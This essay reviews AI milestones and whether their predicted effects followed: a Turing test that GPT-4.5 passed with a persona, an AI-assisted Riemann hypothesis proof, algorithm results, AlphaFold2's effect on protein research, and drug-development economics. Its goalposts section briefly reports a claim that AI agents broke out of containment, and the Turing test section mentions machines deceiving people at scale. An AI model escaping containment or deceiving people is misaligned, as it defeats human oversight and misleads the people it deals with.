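
| System | Undergraduates who chose it as the human | Online workers who chose it | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
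| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. With its persona, GPT-4.5 therefore seemed human more often than the real people did. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier, easier version in which interrogators talked to one partner at a time. The interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations and real people human in 67%.

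Turing's own forecast set a lower pass mark. He predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, so a machine needs to win only 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both met that mark overall, even without a persona, though not among the undergraduates. By that standard the milestone arrived about 25 years late, but whether it counts as reached depends on the pass mark, as it did with AlphaFold2.

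The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, and GPT-4.5 was accordingly instructed not to display much knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence may have seemed the main obstacle to seeming human only in Turing's day. They reject the idea that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person.

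Turing's predicted change in opinion has not followed. People now talk casually of AI models "thinking", but others still contradict them, and the pass did not settle the argument. Jones and Bergen write that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. They think the practical effects matter more, since a machine that can pass for a person could take over work that consists of short conversations, or deceive people on a large scale. Their experiment did not measure these effects, and the pass did not make anything newly possible, because both models were already available to the public.

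### Famous theorems

Simon and Newell's 1957 speech also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem within ten years. That prediction was decades too early, but recent forecasters expected such proofs too late. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a group of famous questions with million-dollar prizes. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

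The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur. A good formula exists for estimating how many primes there are up to any number *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than √n. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude in about six weeks. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it is 17 million lines long.

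The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic, so the milestone is about as well confirmed as any in this collection. Its consequences depend on what people had expected from it.

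Many papers prove a theorem on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of those theorems held without the condition as soon as the hypothesis was proved. This changed little in practice because mathematicians had assumed the hypothesis for decades, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. AI had also proved a weaker version a few weeks earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that this version already had most of the implications for number theory (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

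Mathematicians had hoped above all for new ideas. In March 2026 Tao said they valued such problems partly because they were fairly sure that solving one would require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. It is still unclear whether Alpöge's proof contains either. His attempt at a version in ordinary language ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects people to need years to work out and restate the ideas.

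Proofs used to be scarce, and finding one usually gave the author some understanding of why the result was true. AI can now produce proofs without anyone gaining that understanding, so understanding seems to be the slow step. The same problem appeared in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

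### Faster in theory

Results about algorithms seem more likely to have practical effects, because they concern how quickly computers can do things. Two results from October 2026 show how much the logical and practical consequences can differ.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, is satisfied. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that every method needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Human researchers caught up within days and posted simpler proofs, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

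Hundreds of papers had used this hypothesis, or a stronger version that must be false if this one is, to argue that other problems are hard. In 2015, for example, Backurs and Indyk showed that if the stronger version held, no program could compare two long strings, such as DNA sequences, much faster than the standard method does. Refuting the hypothesis immediately removed this reason to think a faster method was impossible, but it did not give anyone a faster way to compare DNA.

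The new method for 3-SAT may not help software either. Suppose a method took 2^(100n/log₂ n) steps. It would refute the hypothesis, because the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. But it would be faster than trying every combination only if log₂ *n* exceeded 100, so the puzzle would need more than 10³⁰ variables.

In the other result, the gain can be worked out exactly. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that the exponent could not fall below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), reduced it to 1.9992, simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The number of steps falls by a factor of

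n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a billion numbers, the new method saves about 1.6% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the method to halve the work, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The discovery still matters to theorists because it removes a barrier that many of them thought was real, and someone may now lower the exponent further.

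A larger gain comes from one of OpenAI's October results, which cuts the exponent for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, a very common operation in computing, from about 2.37 to 2.25. In theory, that is a threefold saving when *n* is 10,000. But programmers don't use the earlier record-setting methods, because their overheads outweigh the savings at any realistic size, and nobody has yet shown that the new one is different. No faster software has appeared, but only two months have passed, so that is weak evidence that none will.

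Some theorems have no practical consequences. In November, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2009, and the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the result did not change how anyone builds quantum computers and that most experts had never believed in those speed-ups.

### A consequence that came fast

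Aspiring mathematicians felt the effect within months. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published on 29 October 2026 by the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Almost all of them responded before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% said more likely (Romero 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). In the same survey, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent post.

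Working habits had also changed. One group told a visitor about a problem they had been stuck on for months, and they all agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed them an AI-generated proof. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing future research directions in their papers. Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining the machines' proofs, but more than half of the respondents would rather leave the field if that were the only work left.

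These figures come from volunteers, and the researchers caution that the sample is not representative, as Radar Digital notes in *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. Respondents who intend to leave may also end up staying. Funding may have played a part, since similar falls have happened without any AI milestone. When the US government changed its science funding in 2025, the share of young biomedical scientists who thought they would probably stay in academia dropped by 22 percentage points in six months, according to *Before the Exodus?*. But the mathematicians answered specific questions about AI, and their mood seems to have changed with the results. In early August, many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were still optimistic about AI's effect on their work.

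A student can reconsider a career on hearing the news, without having to rebuild anything as factory owners did when they switched to electricity. Effects that work through expectations require few other changes. Universities will probably change more slowly. They have long treated papers as evidence of a mathematician's ability, and AI has made that evidence less reliable too. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that hiring committees give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations.

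### Did the critics move the goalposts?

All four milestones may have been poor proxies, though many AI researchers reply that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. This complaint dates back to at least 1979, when Hofstadter's book quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler's rule that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. By September 2026, he thought both had happened. He accuses those who now ask for a further sign of playing a "shell game", and says that honest sceptics should react as they once promised to.

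He is right that people should keep to what they said. A critic who insisted that AI could not prove great theorems was wrong and should admit it. In August 2026 *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and that judgement was out of date within three months. But promising to panic does not make the reason for panic correct. The sceptics of 2006 relied on the linking assumption that a machine able to solve such problems would also be close to taking over the world. Newell, Shaw and Simon also relied on a linking assumption when they tied chess to human thought.

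One way to tell a fair revision from an excuse is to check when the objection first appeared. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after the fact, but he had made a definite prediction about what a champion program would be like, and he admitted that Deep Blue had proved it wrong. Philosophers had objected to the Turing test since at least the 1960s because people are too ready to see intelligence in simple machines, so nobody invented that criticism to explain away GPT-4.5. The demand for new ideas also came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's remark in March provides a test that could still be passed or failed over the next few years.

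The claim that the proof signals dangerous AI has a weaker record. After Alpöge's announcement, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious "coal mine canary" for such systems. Williams traces the hypothesis's symbolic status to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a hypothetical AI turns the solar system into computing equipment to settle it. That scenario illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, but it does not predict that an AI able to find a proof would be dangerous in general. The actual proof also required far fewer resources.

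The "poor proxy" explanation also gets weaker from one case to the next. McLellan's toothpick and Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything else. GPT-4.5 and Claude are general-purpose models that also write software, summarise documents and answer medical questions, so their success in one area more plausibly reflects a broader ability. However, mathematics has an advantage that most jobs lack, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The theorem is weak evidence of whether such a model can do a particular job, and testing the model on the job itself would be more informative.

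## Natural experiments: how AlphaFold changed protein research

Biologists had wanted more protein structures for decades, whereas few people had been waiting to use a chess champion or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in their own work. In July 2021, DeepMind put hundreds of thousands of protein structures online for free. Economists have since used the release as a natural experiment to estimate what AlphaFold2 changed.

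### How AlphaFold2 works

Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but the sequence doesn't directly reveal its shape. Hill and Stein note that a small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. Even at ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

AlphaFold2 narrows the search with evidence from evolution, as Mohnen and Gans explain in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (2026):

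1. It lines up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from many species.
2. It picks out positions that tend to mutate together, because two such amino acids probably sit close to each other in the folded protein.
3. A neural network, which DeepMind trained on about 170,000 laboratory structures, turns these clues into distances and angles and builds a three-dimensional model.
4. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone of the chain is usually right, and above 90 the finer details usually are too.

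Up to 2016, winning CASP teams rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

AlphaFold2 predicts a static shape, whereas an experiment can also capture the shape a protein takes with a drug, another protein or DNA attached. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that AlphaFold2 had misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids it was most confident about. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and ions, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The studies below concern AlphaFold2.

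### Laboratories kept running experiments

The quarterly number of structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for structures that researchers solve, stayed level or rose slightly after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein had looked for a fall, which might have been expected if predictions were as good as experiments. They counted 61,638 deposits between 2017 and March 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers on new structures at a similar rate. More than 60% of the last deposits used data that researchers had collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

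Researchers also did not move much towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by about one point, which is small given that scores typically vary by more than ten points.

Experiments provide information that AlphaFold's predictions lack. Editors and referees at leading journals also apparently still find new structures valuable, since they accept a steady flow of papers. This is some evidence against the idea that structural biologists may be continuing their experiments only because they prefer the work they trained for.

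AlphaFold2 did change how researchers carry out the experiments. About three-quarters of the structures in the sample came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the resulting pattern. The pattern gives the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (how their peaks line up), and reconstructing the shape requires both. Researchers usually solve this by *molecular replacement*, in which they start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their sequence, so this method was often unavailable for unusual proteins.

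Researchers soon found that they could use a predicted structure as the starting model for molecular replacement. For proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, the share of X-ray structures solved by this method rose 21 percentage points from just under half. Before the release, the share was about 40 points lower for proteins without a close enough relative than for the others. By early 2024, the gap was below ten points. Among structures for which researchers named a starting model, more than half of those without a close relative began from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the rest.

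Researchers must produce a pure protein and grow a usable crystal before they can analyse its structure, so faster analysis does not necessarily lead to more structures. Mohnen and Gans report that the Protein Structure Initiative, a large programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, deposited structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins. AlphaFold2 helps with analysis, the last step, but most projects probably fail earlier. This is a plausible reason for the flat total, although Hill and Stein did not test it.

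### More research on unsolved proteins

To study research that uses structures, Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from a curated database and compared the 92% without an experimental structure (the unsolved proteins) with the 8% that already had one. They counted the papers published about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures.

Scientists had published far more about the solved proteins to begin with, so the economists compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers:

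relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16%, 22% or 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how papers that covered several proteins were counted. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold2's release, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold2 caused the difference.

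These increases are relative. In the version that gives 16%, Hill and Stein's estimates imply that recorded papers per protein fell for both groups, to 61% of their earlier level for solved proteins and 71% for unsolved ones, and 0.71 ÷ 0.61 is about 1.16. The fall is probably due in part to the delay before the database's curators add recent papers. An equal delay for both groups would not affect the comparison, but if curators added papers on little-known proteins sooner, their choices would explain some of the apparent effect.

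Other evidence supports a real effect. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers about solved ones. DeepMind had published no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared short unsolved proteins with and without a prediction. Research on those with a prediction grew much faster. The estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so the comparison confirms the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

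One of these projects was about fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. With AlphaFold's help, the team predicted that three sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. One of the three, Tmem81, had no known structure and no known role in reproduction. Experiments supported the prediction, and the team published the work in *Cell* in 2024.

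### No clear change in early drug work

Hill and Stein ran the same comparison on ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to or affect proteins. Such tests are among the first steps in developing a drug, so AlphaFold could affect their number within a few years, long before any medicine reached patients. The economists found that tests on previously unsolved proteins rose by about 2% relative to tests on solved ones, which was not a significant change.

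This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 22% to a rise of 34%, so early drug work could have grown as much as basic research did. The estimate is noisy partly because so few proteins get tested. Before the release, only 0.4% of unsolved proteins had any recorded tests, and solved proteins had about 60 times as many tests per protein.

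If the effect really is near zero, one explanation is that basic research has to come first, because nobody yet knows what most unsolved proteins do in disease. Hill and Stein think this is more likely than the idea that structural biologists had already solved the proteins that matter for medicine. They doubt that idea, citing an American research programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved medicines target only about 15%.

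Hill went further in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), saying that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. He may be right, but his data can't establish this because they cover one early step over three years, with a wide margin of error.

### More structures of familiar proteins

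Mohnen and Gans studied 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They measured each protein's *coverage*, the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicted with a confidence of at least 70, instead of dividing proteins into solved and unsolved. They tested whether experiments increased more after the release for proteins with high coverage.

Total deposits rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to one with no usable prediction. Follow-up deposits, meaning further structures of proteins that researchers had already solved, rose by 64%. Few real proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter gives more realistic figures of 14% and 21%.

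The 41% is also a relative figure, so it is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones each year. If they switch to 117 and 83, the first group has gained 41% relative to the second, and the total is still 200.

The 41% estimate also depends on the accuracy of statistical adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the *lowest* coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this largely to improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and is especially useful for the large and membrane-bound ones that AlphaFold2 covers less well. They reasonably adjust for seven characteristics, including a protein's length and how often researchers had already studied it by this technique.

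The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. For fully covered proteins, it fell by an estimated 31%, but Mohnen and Gans also found a fall when they tested 2016 as a hypothetical release date, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold2. The first structures that researchers did produce also shifted towards proteins with a close relative that had already been solved.

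| Type of deposit | Change for a fully covered protein |
|---|---|
| New shape of a known protein | +41% |
| Protein bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar sequences | −49% |
| Fold unlike any in the archive | −62% |

New folds make up only about 1.5% of deposits, and the earlier drift may explain part of the last two falls. The pattern still makes sense, because a predicted shape is a useful starting point for studying how a protein moves or binds but partly duplicates what a first structure would have revealed.

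This may affect later AI systems, which learn from the archive. A system like AlphaFold 3 needs structures of bound proteins to learn about binding, and researchers are producing more of them. But future systems will have fewer examples from unfamiliar families, and an individual laboratory has little reason to take that loss into account.

Estimates of such effects can vary a lot with the method. *Folding Knowledge*, apparently an earlier version of the project, reported that publications about well-covered proteins had more than doubled. By June 2026, Mohnen and Gans described the effect on publications as positive but smaller than the effect on deposits.

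### Evidence of a move towards novel proteins

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026), by Sun, Choi and Yin, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about exploration, based on 245,396 structures in the same archive. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group of similar proteins more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

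The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and in papers that cite it. Those papers targeted 38% more novel sequences than other papers from the same period. Researchers also adopted AlphaFold2 quickly. About a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024, and nearly two-fifths of those from cryo-electron microscopy, came with a paper citing AlphaFold2.

Sun and colleagues found a similar change in 248,191 papers that use structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers that discussed genes without an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than in their comparisons. This broadly agrees with Hill and Stein's result on basic research, although the two teams used different databases.

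In November 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, published *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, in which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists. They found that the AlphaFold2 group submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures, which tended to be more novel, but that the group's number of papers rose by only 2.5%.

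Researchers choose whether to use AlphaFold2, so the tool may not have caused these differences. Hill and Stein report that Yu (2026) found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Sun and colleagues' comparison of papers that do and don't cite AlphaFold2 has the same weakness. They found that X-ray structures from citing papers rested on poorer raw data, which suggests that scientists turned to AlphaFold2 for unusually difficult proteins. Those proteins may have been novel whether or not anyone used AI.

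According to Hill and Stein, Qian (2026) compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists moved away from those that AlphaFold2 predicts very well. The shift was stronger for proteins that few other scientists needed. This is the clearest sign so far that predictions are replacing some experiments.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The teams mean different things by a novel protein and compare it with different things.

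| Study | What counts as novel or redirected work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers about proteins that had no experimental structure | Papers about solved proteins | Relative rise |
| Mohnen and Gans | First structure of a protein, family or fold | Proteins with lower coverage | No rise for proteins, falls for families and folds |
| Sun and colleagues | Structure from a group with no earlier deposit | The field's previous trend | Long decline stopped |
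| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Structures unlike earlier ones | Researchers not building on AlphaFold2 | More novel structures |
| Qian | Experiments on less well-predicted proteins | Very well-predicted proteins of the same class | Shift away from the best-predicted |

The definitions alone explain much of the conflict. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, while Mohnen and Gans set the threshold for a family at 50%. If a laboratory solves a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a known one, Sun and colleagues could count it as novel, but Mohnen and Gans would probably place it in an existing family. Its fold would almost certainly be familiar, because proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always have the same fold. Both teams could be right if AlphaFold2 encouraged work on close relatives of known proteins.

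If a share that had been falling by 1.2 points a year stayed flat for three and a half years, it would end up 4.2 points above its old trend. That accounts for almost all of Sun and colleagues' 4.4-point gain, so they found that researchers had stopped moving away from novel proteins, not that they had moved towards them. The decline might also have ended without AlphaFold2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools for proteins appeared at about the same time.

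Mohnen and Gans could not have detected a halt that affected all proteins equally, because they remove changes common to every protein in a given year. Their sample also leaves out proteins that entered the curated database after 2016, and newly catalogued proteins are a likely place for novel work. Sun and colleagues use almost the whole archive.

The remaining disagreement is about well-predicted proteins. Sun and colleagues found the halt mainly among these proteins, but Mohnen and Gans found no overall rise in first structures among them. Distance from a solved protein may explain the difference, since Mohnen and Gans did find more first structures among well-predicted proteins that were close to a solved one. Nobody has yet tried to settle the matter by applying both definitions to the same sample.

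Google DeepMind has an interest in research on AlphaFold because it is the company's own product. It supported Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's work, which their lab describes in *Impacts of AI in Science* as a commission. The lab says that it kept control of the methods and conclusions and that DeepMind did none of the analysis. The other teams report no DeepMind funding, but Mohnen and Gans thank staff at Google and Google DeepMind for their insights, and Sun and colleagues thank participants in a DeepMind seminar. Hill and Stein, Mohnen and Gans, and Sun and colleagues also rely on the confidence scores that AlphaFold2 assigns to its own predictions. Hill and Stein cite several checks in which these scores were a good guide to accuracy.

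### Which predicted effects arrived

Most of the forecasts from 2020 to 2022 had no date or size, so only a loose verdict is possible.

| Predicted effect | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold will change biological research | Arrived | Scientists adopted it quickly and studied more proteins that had lacked structures |
| Predictions will undercut X-ray crystallography | Displaced | The number of experiments held up, and predictions became templates for them |
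| Predictions will lead scientists into unknown areas | Mixed | Work on unsolved proteins grew, but new families and folds did not |
| More proteins will become drug targets | Absent so far | Early tests show no clear rise, with a wide margin of error |

Only AlQuraishi's forecast about crystallography had a deadline, December 2025 at the latest. If the undercutting had begun by then, X-ray work should have fallen most for the proteins that AlphaFold2 covers best. Mohnen and Gans, whose data run to 2025, found no such fall. Qian's result, however, suggests that the undercutting may have begun for the very best predictions.

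AlphaFold may also have benefited people whom the early forecasts overlooked. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found that it helped researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of papers in top journals. These researchers often lack the equipment to solve protein structures themselves.

By 2024, papers linking previously unsolved proteins to disease had risen sharply relative to those on solved proteins. If Hill and Stein are right that missing biological knowledge was holding drug developers back, tests of drug molecules on the previously unsolved proteins should start to increase over the next few years. Flat testing despite a growing number of papers would mean that something else is the obstacle.

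## Drug pipeline records: from genomes and protein structures to medicines

Twenty years before AlphaFold2, people had similar hopes for the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its scientists announced a draft in June 2000 and an essentially complete sequence in April 2003. Some forecasts about the project included dates, so they are easier to judge than most forecasts about AlphaFold.

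### What geneticists expected by 2010

In a 1999 lecture, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. He learns that his genes multiply his risk of heart disease by 2.5, of colon cancer by 4 and of lung cancer by 6. His doctor uses the results to choose a drug for his cholesterol, and John joins a support group for smokers at high genetic risk.

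When the draft genome came out, Collins expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that, according to Nicholas Wade's New York Times article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (2010).

By 2010 anyone could buy a genetic test by post, but the results revealed little about common diseases. Paynter and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women*, followed 19,313 healthy women for about 12 years, during which 777 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. They scored each woman on 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease or its causes. The ten-year risk was 3.0% in the third of women with the lowest scores and 3.7% in the third with the highest. Once the researchers took account of ordinary risk factors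 such as blood pressure and cholesterol, the genetic score did not improve their predictions, but knowing whether a woman's parents had had early heart attacks still did.

The genetic risk of common diseases is spread over thousands of variants with tiny effects, and early studies were too small to find most of them. The forecast had assumed that a manageable number of genes, each with a sizeable effect, would explain much of the risk. Khera and colleagues (2018) built a score for heart disease from 6.6 million variants and used it to identify 8% of people as having at least three times the normal risk. A test about as informative as John's therefore became possible roughly eight years late, but most doctors still don't use one.

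Collins wrote in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals. He added that people tend to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones.

Developments since then partly support him. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs well under $1,000. Doctors routinely check tumours for mutations that determine which drug will work. In 2002, a systematic search of tumour DNA found that about two-thirds of melanomas carry a mutation in a gene called BRAF, and American regulators approved a drug against the mutant protein in 2011. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, took longer. It targets a gene that genome-wide studies identified in 2007 and 2008, and regulators first approved the treatment in late 2023.

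Some other gene therapies depended less on the project than they might seem to. Luxturna, which American regulators approved in 2017 for an inherited form of blindness, replaces a gene that researchers linked to the disease in the 1990s. Such treatments needed a safe way to carry a gene into cells, which took decades to develop.

On the whole, the predicted consequences came late. The effects have been large for cancer and rare diseases but are still small for the prevention of common diseases, which Collins had illustrated with the example of John.

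A 2001 report by the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey, described in Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), was more pessimistic. It warned that the genome would flood the industry with poorly understood targets (the molecules in the body, usually proteins, that drugs act on). It predicted that companies would pursue some of these targets anyway, which would raise failure rates and costs and lengthen timelines. Pearlman notes that productivity did decline for much of this century. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research had been falling since about 1950, so the later decline is only weak evidence that the genome made matters worse.

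### From target to approved drug

The stages of drug development differ greatly in cost and failure rate. The times and success rates in the table for human trials and review come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the trade association BIO and its partners. The other figures come from *How to improve R&D productivity*, by Paul and colleagues (2010).

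| Stage | What developers find out | Typical time | Share that pass | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Can chemists find a molecule that acts on the target, and refine it? | 4.5 years | 51% | $13.5 million |
| Preclinical | Does it seem safe in animals? | 1 year | 69% | $5 million |
| Phase I | Do people tolerate it, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% | $15 million |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | 29% | $40 million |
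| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% | $150 million |
| Review | Do regulators approve it? | 1.3 years | 91% | $40 million |

The times add up to 16 years, slightly more than the average of 12 to 15 years in Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). The cost figures are old and trials have since become more expensive, so the figures are more useful for comparing stages than for budgeting.

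The chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market is the product of the later success rates:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

About 12 or 13 drugs therefore have to enter human trials for each one that regulators approve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives different success rates for the three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists as about 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%. Multiplying these by the same review rate gives an overall approval rate of about 6%.

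Because the rates multiply, a 20% *relative* rise in any one of them increases approvals per drug tested by 20%. But phases where more drugs fail have more room for improvement. Raising Phase I success from 52% to 62% lifts the overall rate from 8% to 9.5%, whereas raising Phase II success from 29% to 39% lifts it to 10.7%. Even a perfect Phase I record would only about double the number of approvals, while a perfect Phase II record would more than triple it.

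Preventing failures in Phase II would also save the most money. Based on the table's figures, companies spend about $1.35 billion for each approved drug, including the failures but not the cost of tying up capital for years. The next table shows what happens if a fifth of the failures at one stage become successes and everything else stays the same.

| Stage with a fifth fewer failures | Overall success rate | Fall in spending per approved drug |
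|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | – |
| Phase I | 9.4% | 9% |
| Phase II | 11.9% | 25% |
| Phase III | 9.1% | 12% |
| Review | 8.1% | 2% |

If AI made the whole discovery stage free, spending per approved drug would fall by about 36%. Cutting Phase II failures by only a fifth would save more than two-thirds as much. If AI made discovery instantaneous, development would still take 11.5 years, so by Amdahl's law the whole process would be about 1.4 times as fast. In *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, similarly suggested that AI might eventually save five years of discovery but could not bypass safety trials in people.

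Published estimates support the same conclusion. Szalay, writing for the OECD, drew on a 2021 analysis by Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano and reported that a fifth fewer failures at *every* step would halve the cost of a project. The table's figures give a saving of about 45%. Szalay added that lowering failure rates is generally the best way to save money, except in the earliest stages, where running fewer experiments matters more. Bender and a larger group published another paper on the question in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. His co-author Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase II, brought the greatest benefit.

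### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

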